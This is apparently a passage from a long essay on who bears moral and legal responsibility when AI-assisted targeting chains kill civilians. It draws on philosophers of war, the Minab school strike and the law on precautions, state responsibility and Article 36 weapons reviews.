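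This is the most useful reply to Sparrow, but its first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it concerns civilians' total risk. Software that halves the number of civilians killed per strike but lets an army strike three times as often makes civilians less safe. When armed forces advertise how many more targets they can hit with such software, that increase would have to be offset by fewer civilian deaths per strike.

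Seumas Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. He denies that any special form of carelessness is needed. In his view, designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller calls this joint responsibility, meaning that each person is responsible for their own act and, together with the others, for the outcome.

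Without limits, this view would blame too many people, since everyone who builds a perception module knows that it will sometimes be wrong. But Miller also argues that unpredictability comes in degrees, and that a weapon may be acceptable if, for example, it cannot learn during a mission, carries a small warhead, and operates where civilians left long ago. On that basis, the people to blame are those who ignored such limits or never set them. Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) likewise argues that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy. Michael Robillard goes furthest, concluding in the Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us".

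Other critics would spread responsibility across institutions. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would distribute it along the military chain of command. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) also includes civilian leaders, contractors and defence officials, and divides accountability into kinds that institutions can assign separately. The company might pay compensation, the commander might lose a promotion, and somebody else might face criminal charges. The paper's method for finding a fair distribution is to ask what rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the executive, the general or the lieutenant with the drone. Someone who might turn out to be the lieutenant would insist that the drone's suppliers also face consequences. The paper also describes computer simulations that defence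 consultants use to test tactics. These indirectly influence what the military buys, but they include no civilians.

Such rules have the same weakness as a commander's promise to take the blame, because they can hold someone responsible who was not at fault. They work better for future deaths. Once an institution gives someone a clear duty, such as testing two modules together, that person can fail in it and deserve blame. Miller makes the same point when he says that armed forces can close gaps by redesigning roles.

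Sparrow's position has since shifted. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some restricted settings than its critics usually admit, and he places more weight on whether such killing respects its victims.

### When the machine is a chain of modules

Sparrow's imagined aircraft does everything itself and has its own reasons for acting. In existing kill chains, each module does one narrow job, and there is usually a person at the end. The perception module that labelled the tanker a launcher had no goals beyond the ones its developers gave it. Simpson and Müller suggest that engineers lose responsibility for a system only when it can choose its own goals, and no such module comes close to that. The module's developers could not predict every label, but they could measure its error rate. So Sparrow's claim that autonomy cuts the connection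 between programmers and results is much weaker for a chain of modules.

His point about warnings, however, becomes more troubling, because if makers can pass responsibility on by disclosing a weakness, everyone in a chain can do so. The detector's maker warns that people should review the labels. The recommendation module's maker specifies that the module needs verified inputs. The officer assumes that somebody tested all this before it reached the unit. Each step sounds reasonable, but nobody has checked the truck. Sparrow described a version of this problem in 2007, when he wrote that if a fighter pilot relies on a computer to tell friend from foe, it is an open question who is responsible for the computer's answer.

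Miller illustrates joint action with an analyst who studies video of a man who may be burying a bomb, and an operator who fires if the analyst confirms it. They share the aim of killing the man if, and only if, they know that he is laying a bomb. The "only if" condition rules out killing a farmer who is digging a ditch. When programs replace both people, one produces a label and the other fires when it receives the label, but neither has the shared aim. Any caution then has to come from the person who connected the two programs and decided what the second would do with a doubtful label from the first.

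In a chain of modules, the accountability gap usually comes from how people divided up the work. Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any accountability gap around military AI results from deliberate or negligent institutional choice. He thinks that as machines become too fast to interrupt, responsibility moves to the people who authorise them and set their limits. In the case of the two modules with a shared blind spot, each maker met its specification and the officer followed the training. If the integrator had the job of testing the modules together, the integrator is at fault. If nobody had that job, the officials who left it out when they drew up the contracts are at fault.

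Two kinds of gap remain. Some errors would escape any reasonable test, and Simpson and Müller's flood is the right comparison for those. In other cases many people are to blame, but their faults are small and the harm is enormous. The blame that five slightly careless people deserve does not seem to match the deaths of more than a hundred schoolchildren. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses such wrongs, along with the widespread view that organisations such as a state or a health service are agents in their own right and can deserve blame beyond what their members deserve.

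The philosopher Isaac Taylor examined whether collective responsibility could fill the responsibility gap for AI and found it of limited use. Some models of it do not apply to AI, and others apply but do not solve the problems caused by having no responsible individual. Collective responsibility is even harder to apply to a kill chain, which may not be a single group. The Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command and Palantir have no common body that deliberates and decides for all three. The American state is a more plausible candidate for blame, because it runs the databases, writes the contracts and fights the war.

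### Criteria for blaming people upstream

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because leaders learn to accept "full responsibility" as a ritual without consequences for them. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats an official who objected to a policy the same as one who pushed it through. He proposed examining what each person contributed, knew and was free to do. Thompson argued that an official who could not have foreseen a particular mistake may still be to blame if they should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely.

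Theories of complicity deal with people who contribute to a wrong that others commit. More than a thousand aircraft took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, so each crew contributed only a tiny part of the firestorm. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that every crew member was still accountable for the destruction, because they intentionally took part in it together. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong is enough for blame, even without a shared intention. On their account, the blame grows with the gravity of the wrong, the contributor's knowledge and freedom, the size of the contribution, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

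The two theories differ over suppliers of general-purpose tools. An engineer who builds a targeting module intends it to be used in strikes, so Kutz's theory covers her. A developer who works on a general language model has no such intention, but Lepora and Goodin's theory covers her once she knows how the customer is using it.

Neither theory applies unless somebody committed a wrong to which the others could contribute. The officer who ordered the strike on the tanker honestly meant to hit a launcher. The manager who cut the testing short is at fault, but for his own negligence and not as an accomplice to the officer. Lavender, the Israeli target-rating program, fits the idea of complicity better. If the officers' accounts are accurate, an engineer who kept the program running while knowing how briefly officers checked the names took part in a wrongful practice. (Criminal complicity has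 stricter requirements.)

Four criteria follow from this work.

*Knowledge.* What did the person know about the component's weaknesses and its use, and what should he or she have found out?

*Contribution.* How much did the person's work matter to the outcome? The causal shares calculated earlier can help here.

Thompson regards "someone else would have done it" as a poor excuse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse, and other companies carried on the work. On Kutz's view, an employee who refuses to work on such a project avoids taking part in it, even if the project continues. However, a careful engineer who leaves may be replaced by a careless one. That can be a good reason to stay, but only if the engineer uses the position to prevent harm.

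*Chance to object.* Could the person have warned someone, refused or delayed, and at what cost?

The data keeper at Minab was whichever office maintained the school's entry in the database. Its staff knew that planners relied on the database, and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had shown what a wrong entry could do. Their contribution was large if, as officials reported, the coordinates came from that data. No other office had the duty to correct the entry, so they cannot easily argue that they were replaceable. But they may have had far more entries than they had time to check, and the platform was supposed to warn users about old intelligence. A keeper who reported the backlog to superiors and relied on those warnings deserves little blame, but one who knew that users were ignoring the warnings and did nothing deserves more.

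A model developer usually knows less about the individual strike and more about the component. She cannot foresee the tanker, but she can know that the training pictures contain hardly any tankers. Filler describes a system trained in cities that flags normal rural behaviour. If the developer clearly reports such limits to the module's users, she has done most of what we can ask of her. Her best chance to object is before delivery, and afterwards she may never learn how the module performs. If she hides a bad result, or a manager removes it from the report, whoever did so is to blame for the users not knowing about it.

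The integrator often has the weakest excuse. It is usually the best placed to find faults that appear only when modules work together, and its objections carry weight because an army cannot easily replace it in the middle of a war. For Minab, Palantir's share of the blame depends largely on what it did about the missing check for old intelligence. If the company had proposed one and officials had turned it down, most of the blame would move to them. If it knew that staff were counting on a check that didn't exist and said nothing, much of the blame would stay with the company, especially the managers who could have spoken up.

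### Can an engineer become a target?

Responsibility can have a harsher consequence than blame, because it may affect whom the other side is allowed to kill. Walzer defends the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may attack one another, whichever side is in the right, and that civilians are immune. He makes a partial exception for munitions workers, who may be attacked in the factory but not at home, because they make what soldiers need to fight. He distinguishes them from farmers, who make what soldiers need to live.

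Jeff McMahan rejects this view in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that people lose their right not to be attacked when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, so soldiers who fight in a just cause by legitimate means do not lose it. He calls this loss *liability*, and a person can be liable without being to blame. In one of his examples, a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through a freak accident and veers towards a pedestrian. The driver has done nothing wrong, but she chose an activity that she knew could endanger others, so McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way to survive.

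On this view, an engineer who supplies targeting software for an unjust war shares responsibility for a threat to the enemy's soldiers as well as its civilians. McMahan adds that most civilians bear too little responsibility to be liable to be killed, and that an attack on a person must help avert the threat. Killing someone who finished a detector two years ago would avert nothing. He also thinks the law should go on protecting civilians, because almost every side believes its own war is just.

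Cécile Fabre, in *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), applies a similar theory to people who supply armies. She rejects Walzer's distinction between supplying guns and supplying food, since an army needs both to fight. She focuses instead on how much each person contributes to unjust killing, and argues that most arms workers contribute too little individually for anyone to be justified in killing them. Software developers may have less of this protection, because a team of five may write a recommendation module that an army uses in every strike, while one worker among thousands in a shell factory makes little difference.

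International law distinguishes civilians who take a direct part in hostilities from those who do not. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that set three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm to one side, or death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, which the ICRC takes to mean in one causal step. And its purpose must be to support one side against the other. Designing and manufacturing weapons normally do not meet these conditions, because someone else still has to use the weapon. Even a civilian who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop does not take a direct part, though one who plants it does.

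Under the ICRC's wider test for coordinated operations, a person who does not cause the harm alone still takes a direct part in hostilities if their act is an integral part of a specific operation that causes it. Examples include analysing tactical intelligence and passing it to the attacking force, and operating an armed drone as part of a team of specialists. The ICRC's guidance is not binding, and the United States has not accepted it as a statement of the law.

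The four views have different implications for engineers, depending on when and where they work.

| View | Finished a detector two years ago and has left | Retrains it at a company office during the war | Adjusts it in the targeting cell during a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer | Immune | Open to attack at the office, but not at home, if software counts as weaponry | Open to attack |
| McMahan | Immune | Possibly liable, if the war is unjust and an attack would help to stop it | Probably liable, on the same conditions |
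| Fabre | Immune | Liable only if the war is unjust and her own contribution is significant | Probably liable, if the war is unjust |
| ICRC | Immune | Immune, although the office may be a lawful target | Open to attack while doing so |

Under the ICRC's test, a conscientious engineer who joins the cell to correct bad labels during a strike loses her immunity from attack for as long as she is doing it, while a manager who cuts testing short at the company's headquarters keeps his. The test does not depend on whether the war is just or whether the engineer was careful.

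## Which links does the law of war bind?

The enemy may lawfully attack the engineer who adjusts labels in the targeting cell during a strike. Whether she also owes a legal duty to the civilians on the road is a separate question that depends mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The duties to verify the target, limit civilian harm and refrain from disproportionate attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to call off an attack is not limited to particular people, so it also covers the crew that fires.

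### Who plans and who decides

At the conference that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only high commanders could realistically carry these duties. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that state practice has since moved away from this view, and that Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. The British military manual extends the duties from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack.

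The commander who approves a strike clearly meets this test, as does the targeteer, the staff member who builds the case for attacking a particular object. The person who sets a system's threshold or chooses its data sources is a less obvious case, because her job looks like software configuration. But when officers lowered Lavender's threshold, they changed which men the army would attack, so an officer who does this during a campaign is surely planning attacks. A developer who chose a default threshold years before the war was not planning an attack.

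The law is unsettled between these two cases. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes a dispute over whether the duty of precautions already applies when a weapon is being programmed. Those who think it does rely partly on the words "constant care", which apply to military operations in general. Even on that reading, the Protocol binds states and the people who fight for them, and it imposes no duty of precaution on a software company as such. States also have duties in peacetime, such as training their forces in the law and, for parties to the Protocol, reviewing new weapons.

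None of the three states that fought in Iran in February 2026 is a party to the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, still binds all three. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, notes that the ICRC's study of custom includes the duty of precautions as Rule 15. A speaker at a roundtable held by the IIHL (2021), an institute in Sanremo that teaches this law, agreed that custom requires precautions but said that states disagree about the exact scope and wording of the rule. The United States accepts that its forces owed the people in the school some checking, so a dispute with it would be about how much.

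### From a pool of candidates to one building

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that armed forces select targets in stages, narrowing a large pool of candidates by applying political, military and legal criteria one after another. He divides verification into four tasks. Staff must gather information about a candidate, assess how reliable the information is, decide whether the candidate is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they assessed. He then places each task in NATO's targeting cycle for planned attacks.

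| Stage | How the pool narrows | What verification requires |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and discovery | Political leaders choose the kinds of target, and staff look for examples | Detections that are accurate and recent enough to build on |
| Target development | Staff keep candidates that matter to the enemy's operations | A file on each candidate, preferably from independent sources |
| Quality control | Staff test the intelligence behind each candidate | A judgement of how accurate, credible and current the file is |
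| Validation | Staff put candidates on approved, restricted or no-strike lists | A legal finding that the object is a military objective |
| Nomination and approval | The commander ranks and approves targets | A check that the legal finding still holds |
| Positive identification | The crew recognises the target before firing | Confirmation that this is the object in the file |

Each stage does only part of the work of verifying a target. The duty to verify applies to the particular object being attacked, so the fact that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that a given truck is a rocket launcher. The duty also continues until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting an object on an approved list does not end the duty to check it.

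This account helps locate the failure in each case. If the tracker swaps the launcher and the tanker under the bridge, the legal finding about the launcher was correct, but the staff lost track of which vehicle it applied to. At Minab, on the simplest account, the missile hit the building in the file, so the last task succeeded. The file was wrong, and quality control or validation was the stage for discovering that. Sari considers quality control harder to automate than most stages because it involves judging how credible a source is. Checking whether a source is old is much easier, and Palantir added such a check to Maven after the strike.

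With an autonomous weapon, part of target verification happens after launch. The Israeli Harpy circles an area and dives on radars whose signals match its library. Its operator has already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the signal the weapon detects is what makes the object a hostile radar. Sari contrasts the Harpy with a weapon modelled on Rafael's SPICE-250 bomb, which would search an area for several kinds of vehicle and compare its camera images with patterns learned from pictures. Those patterns only stand in for the legally relevant features, so the weapon could confuse a tanker with a launcher.

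The ICRC holds that legal judgements may never pass to a machine, so whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be able to judge in advance whether every strike it might make is lawful. Sari replies that at activation there is no particular target to judge, so the ICRC's premise would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He would allow a machine to verify targets if it does so reliably enough, and would require a person wherever that is feasible and the person would do it better. His objection is convincing, but the people who deploy the weapon can meet his standard only if they know how often it makes errors such as mistaking a tanker for a launcher, and they may never receive that figure.

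### Old data and unchecked tools

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), published less than a month after the strike, researcher Marta Bo applies Article 57 to an earlier link in the chain. She points out that planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that if someone fed the system outdated information, the failure to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions, which means a person could breach the duty without ever seeing the target.

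Later reporting complicates Bo's premise. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's said Maven did not flag the file. Her argument is strong if officers switched off or ignored a warning. If the software could not give such a warning, nobody misconfigured it, and the fault was relying on a tool without asking what it checked.

In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, argues that when software processes the intelligence, verifying a target includes checking the software's accuracy and reliability. On her view, a person at the end of the chain does not satisfy the duty to verify if poorly tested systems have filtered everything that person sees. She would base the requirement to check the software on either that duty or the duty to take care in choosing the means of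 attack. The duty to verify is the simpler basis because it avoids the question of whether decision-support software is a "means" of attack.

Older authorities support her. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. It found that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists checking the accuracy and reliability of information first among its feasible precautions. Staff cannot do this if a module passes on the label "launcher" without its score of 0.55.

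Before a campaign, a commander can ask for test results from similar conditions and find out which errors the system does not check for, though no commander can audit a neural network on the night of a strike.

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, if there is doubt whether a school, house or place of worship is being used for military action, attackers must presume that it is not. An attacker who trusts an old file has no doubt, but a warning that the file is out of date should create some. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari reports that Britain applies the presumption only when doubt is "substantial", that Norway requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, that France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and that the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation.

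In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, an officer who had only the recommendation module's test certificate would think 68% of its nominations were right, which is enough under the Norwegian standard. Because of the blind spot, only 30% are actually right, and an officer who knew this could not attack on the nomination alone. Sari and several other scholars reject a fixed threshold and would let the required certainty depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

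### What was practicable at the time

The main counterargument is that Article 57 requires only what is feasible. An ICRC draft would have obliged attackers to *ensure* that their targets were military, but governments rejected it as unrealistic. They settled on a duty to make feasible efforts, so a mistake that kills children does not by itself prove a breach. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations such as the danger to troops sent to collect more information and the other demands on drones and analysts. The ICRC acknowledges that feasibility often remains controversial.

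A defender of the Minab planners could say that they had more than a thousand targets for the first day, few analysts, and an order that arrived late. Gbele, citing the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, answers that journalists identified the school from public sources, so the armed forces could have done so too. The comparison is a little unfair, because the journalists already knew which building to look at.

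Suppose it takes an hour to compare one target with a recent satellite image and a map. A thousand targets would take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 analysts. That was practicable for the United States if the work started a week or two before the war, but not for an officer with an hour left before launch. The case therefore depends on when the duty begins, and Sari holds that it runs from the start of planning until the attack. He also cites Kimberley Trapp's argument that states must develop the means of gathering information that their resources allow. If she is right, the American failure to connect the analyst's 2019 note to the target database is a legal problem as well as an administrative one.

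### Why proportionality resists software

Software can help greatly with part of the proportionality judgement. Armed forces already use programs to estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people are likely to be inside it. But civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of comparison.

Suppose a launcher is parked beside a house with five people inside. If the launcher is empty and its army is retreating, most commanders would probably hold fire. If its crew is about to fire at a crowded city, many would attack. Images of the two scenes could be identical, because the cases differ in the course of the battle and the commander's plans. Engineers also lack a set of correct answers to train a module on, because lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have made the decision, and reasonable commanders disagree.

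An army can make the proportionality judgement computable by deciding it in advance, as with the allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that two of the Israeli officers described. This allowance gives every man in a category the same value, whatever he is doing and whatever his death would achieve that day. Such a fixed value is hard to reconcile with a rule about the advantage of a particular attack.

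Proportionality also depends on verification, because the rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. Staff who believe a school is a naval building will not count the people inside as civilians and will credit the strike with some military value. The planners at Minab could have done this calculation perfectly and concluded that the attack was lawful.

Sari also argues that if an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody can complete the proportionality judgement before launch. The weapon could send its data back to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the judgement itself, which he thinks current AI cannot do adequately. Or its makers could program it to break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which is the safest choice but would give the weapon fewer uses.

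### The state's responsibility

Individuals hold these duties for their own part of the chain, but a state is responsible for all of its organs. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A state is responsible if conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of every state organ counts as the state's, whatever the organ's function or rank. The Defense Intelligence Agency's old record, Central Command's vetting and the officer's approval are therefore all conduct of the United States, and Iran need not find out which of them failed. The Commission's commentary says the state is responsible even when its agents disobey orders, and cites Article 91 of the Protocol as confirmation.

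A state acts only through people, but a module's mistake still involves human conduct because people chose the module, connected it and relied on it. Even if the operator had no real influence on the result, the decision to deploy the system is the conduct of the officials who made it.

A breach is harder to establish than attribution. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin describe a dispute about honest mistakes, in which some scholars think that the ban on making civilians the object of attack covers only deliberate attacks. Recklessness or indifference about whether a target is civilian could still violate the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran relied on this second ban. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, as quoted in *UN report finds "reasonable grounds" for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026),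 an article on the partisan World Socialist Web Site. Breaching the duty of precautions requires no intent, only a failure to do something feasible.

The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body the two states set up after their war, decided a case much like Minab on that basis. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft attacking the airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs around the Ayder school and killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren. The Commission was not persuaded that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, and recognised that someone might have loaded the same wrong targeting data into the computers of two aircraft. It never established exactly what had gone wrong, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. Eritrea was not a party to the Protocol, so the Commission applied Article 57's standard as customary law.

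It is less clear whose knowledge counts. The officer who approved the Minab strike may never have known of the analyst's 2019 note. If feasibility depends only on what that officer could find out, the state may escape responsibility because its agencies did not share information. The better view is that the state's knowledge includes what its organs know and could practicably have passed on. The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing thought it wrong to prosecute leaders whom another agency had misinformed about the Chinese embassy, but that agency belonged to the same state. Bo and colleagues caution that linking several agents' failures into one breach remains difficult.

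Some deaths will still involve no breach of the law of war, because a flaw can escape every practicable test even when everyone in the chain takes feasible precautions. The state then owes nothing under that law. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for such harm as well, but no treaty provides for this.

### Contractors and allies

A contractor's conduct counts as the state's if the law gives the contractor governmental authority, or if the contractor acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The engineer who corrects labels in the cell on an officer's orders probably meets this test, while a developer who makes a coding mistake at the company's headquarters probably doesn't. The state is usually still responsible when the developer's mistake leads to a killing, because its armed forces launched the missile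 and any failure to test what they bought is their own. It can avoid responsibility only if they could not feasibly have found the mistake.

A state that helps an ally commit a violation is responsible for its help only if it knows the circumstances. A state that passes on outdated coordinates in good faith would not be responsible on this ground, but one that keeps sending target lists after learning that the recipient strikes them without checking might be. The recipient must verify the targets in either case. The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to "ensure respect" for their rules, but Bo and colleagues report disagreement about whether this covers the conduct of other states.

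Proving what an ally knew can be difficult. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a bridge at Varvarin in Serbia and killed ten people. Survivors and relatives sued Germany, whose aircraft had not dropped the bombs, for supporting the campaign. The German courts rejected the claims, partly because the claimants could not show that German personnel had known the details of the attack.

### Who can claim, and what they can get

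A responsible state must stop the violation, make full reparation and, if the circumstances call for it, offer guarantees that the violation will not happen again. Iran, as the injured state, can demand this for Minab. Other states may also invoke American responsibility, because the rules protect an interest that all states share. The ICRC considers that these states must act to restore respect for the law.

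None of this gives Iran a court where it can sue the United States. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and a 1955 treaty that had let Iran bring cases there ended in 2019. The United States can also veto any compensation scheme in the UN Security Council. Ethiopia and Eritrea had a claims commission only because both governments agreed to one.

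The families are in a weaker position. *State Responsibility for Warlike Acts of the Armed Forces* (Kalshoven, 1991) traces Article 91 to an almost identical rule in the Hague Convention of 1907. The drafting of the 1907 rule gives some support to the idea that governments meant it to benefit injured people directly, but national courts have mostly refused claims by individuals. If Iran did obtain compensation, it would traditionally decide how much reached the families.

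In practice, governments more often pay *ex gratia*, without accepting that they owe anything. Iran sued the United States over Iran Air Flight 655, and the two settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims and expressed deep regret, but admitted no legal liability. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, again voluntarily.

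For a family that has lost its income, an ex gratia payment can be better than a legal claim that no court will hear. But the paying government decides who receives money and how much, and it need not explain what happened. A state owes reparation when it breaches the law, and reparation must cover the whole injury. It can include money and an acknowledgement of the wrong. The state may also have to guarantee that the breach won't happen again, which could oblige it to repair the chain, for example by connecting its intelligence databases or testing its modules together.

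## Must each component pass a legal weapons review?

A state can guarantee after a killing that the breach won't happen again, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to look for faults earlier. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article, written in 1977, doesn't define its key terms, and lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets needs a review. If it does, they must also settle whether the review should cover the module, the whole chain, or the chain as a particular army will use it.

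### Who reviews, and how many states do it

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but in 2019 a researcher counted fewer than 20 that were known to review new weapons. Buchan (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that many parties probably neglect this duty. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot check how thorough the known ones are.

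The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 36, but they review weapons anyway. The United States does so as policy and has explicitly denied that Article 36 is customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to make sure that a state uses only lawful means, but it has not accepted a legal duty to conduct them. Buchan argues that the Geneva Conventions impose a narrower duty, because they require states to "ensure respect" for the law of war, and a state can't do that without checking a weapon before its forces use it. That duty would bind the United States, but it starts later than Article 36, which applies from the first study, and it covers only the law of war.

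Article 36 lets each state decide who conducts the review. Some states have standing committees, while others could assign it to a single official or even to a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review an AI system, since reviewers have to understand how engineers trained and tested it. Reviewers also need to know more law than a targeting adviser, because the article covers every rule of international law that binds the state. For example, a module that searches the phone records of a whole population raises questions about the right to privacy.

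A state that buys a system must do its own review, even if the manufacturer or another government has declared the system lawful. One reason is that the buyer may combine it with equipment the seller never considered, as armies do when they assemble most kill chains.

### A review from start to finish

Buchan draws throughout on the ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews. One of his examples shows how a review would work when an army wants to buy an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages its own targets.

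The reviewers first decide whether Article 36 applies. It clearly does here, because the vehicle is a weapon and the army has never had one like it. They then collect the technical description, the test results and whatever is known about the weapon's effects on health and the environment. The guide recommends consulting military, medical, technical and environmental experts, because lawyers alone cannot judge this material.

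Next, the reviewers look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as the law does for chemical weapons. They find none for a machine gun mounted on a wheeled vehicle, so they turn to the general rules, including the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use and ignore far-fetched misuse. In tests, the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less reliably at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather.

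Because Article 36 covers weapons prohibited in "some or all circumstances", the reviewers can approve the vehicle with conditions. They might give commanders a checklist of speed, terrain and weather, and have the army add it to the operating procedures. The Australian defence department's 2024 guide allows reviewers to find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

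A reviewer cannot decide in advance whether a future attack will be proportionate, but can warn commanders about the risks. Buchan applies this to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli program that tracks men on target lists to their homes. Because the program leads to strikes on family homes, he thinks a review must alert commanders to the risk of excessive civilian deaths and require a careful estimate before each attack. The review should also make them consider waiting or using a smaller bomb.

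For software of this kind, "expected use" is the hardest part of the test to apply. Reviewers relying on the Israeli army's directives would have assumed that an analyst examined each of Lavender's targets independently, but officers said they spent 20 seconds on each name. Reviewers can't observe how software will be used before it is fielded, so they should state how much human checking their approval assumes.

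Reviewers can also learn less from good test results for an AI system than for a rifle. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network produces a particular output, so nobody can be sure that a high score will hold up outside the test. Some systems keep learning after approval, and an enemy can manipulate a system's inputs, for example by altering a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport. If the engineers cannot reassure the reviewers, Buchan thinks the reviewers should limit the system to defence, stable surroundings or constant human control, and reject it if no limit is good enough.

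### Is a recommendation module a weapon, a means or a method?

Lawyers generally agree that a weapon is something forces can use to carry out an attack, and most states that conduct reviews extend the term to weapon systems. Whether a review must cover a component then depends on whether the component is an integral part of the system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, said in a 2017 joint paper that reviewers of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor that is a critical part of it. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because nothing interrupts the sequence from detecting a rocket to intercepting it.

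A recommendation module whose output goes to a person doesn't fit this description so easily, and the broader view relies on the other two terms. A common definition of "means of warfare" covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan applies it to Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel, an Israeli program that nominates buildings as targets. He thinks all three need a review because they shape the choice of targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or navigates a ship does not need one.

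A "method" is a way of using weapons that forms part of how a force fights, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks. In an article on decision-support systems, Klaudia Klonowska proposed a test based on what the software does in an attack rather than what kind of object it is. Buchan reads her as suggesting that these systems may be means of warfare, but that the label matters little because they are at least methods and therefore need a review. The ICRC regards decision support built into a weapon platform as a means, and decision support that influences how forces use their weapons as a method.

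On the narrow reading, reviewers examine only what does the damage. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally, and a 1979 Army regulation confined weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". The practical arguments for this line are that it is easy to apply and that legal advisers check individual strikes anyway. A broader duty would also overwhelm the few states that do reviews, because almost everything an army owns, including its radios, affects its offensive capability in some way.

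The narrow reading leaves out the part of the chain where many wrongful deaths begin. At Minab, a perfect review of the Tomahawk missile would probably have changed nothing. The broad reading can be limited, for example by reviewing only software whose mistakes, if nobody catches them, could change which person or building is attacked. That would cover a target recommender but not a radio.

Blanchard and Bruun consider it clear that autonomous weapons need a legal review. They find this less clear for decision-support systems, and especially for sub-components such as critical software, and note that states have not yet addressed the question systematically. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further than any of the lawyers and treats the AI-enabled kill chain itself as a weapon system. If governments accepted that, even the narrow reading would require a review of the whole chain.

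### Components that pass separately

Even a state that reviews every module can miss a dangerous combination. In the earlier example, 50 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones.

Reviewers who examine the recommendation module alone see a certificate showing that it passes 10% of false flags. At that rate, 68% of its nominations are correct. The reviewers might well approve it on condition that an officer confirms each target.

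Reviewers who examine the assembled system run the module on the actual detector's output. They discover the two components' shared blind spot, which lowers the proportion of correct nominations to 30%, and send the system back. Suppose the engineers retrain the module until it passes 10% in the joint test too, and the reviewers approve the system.

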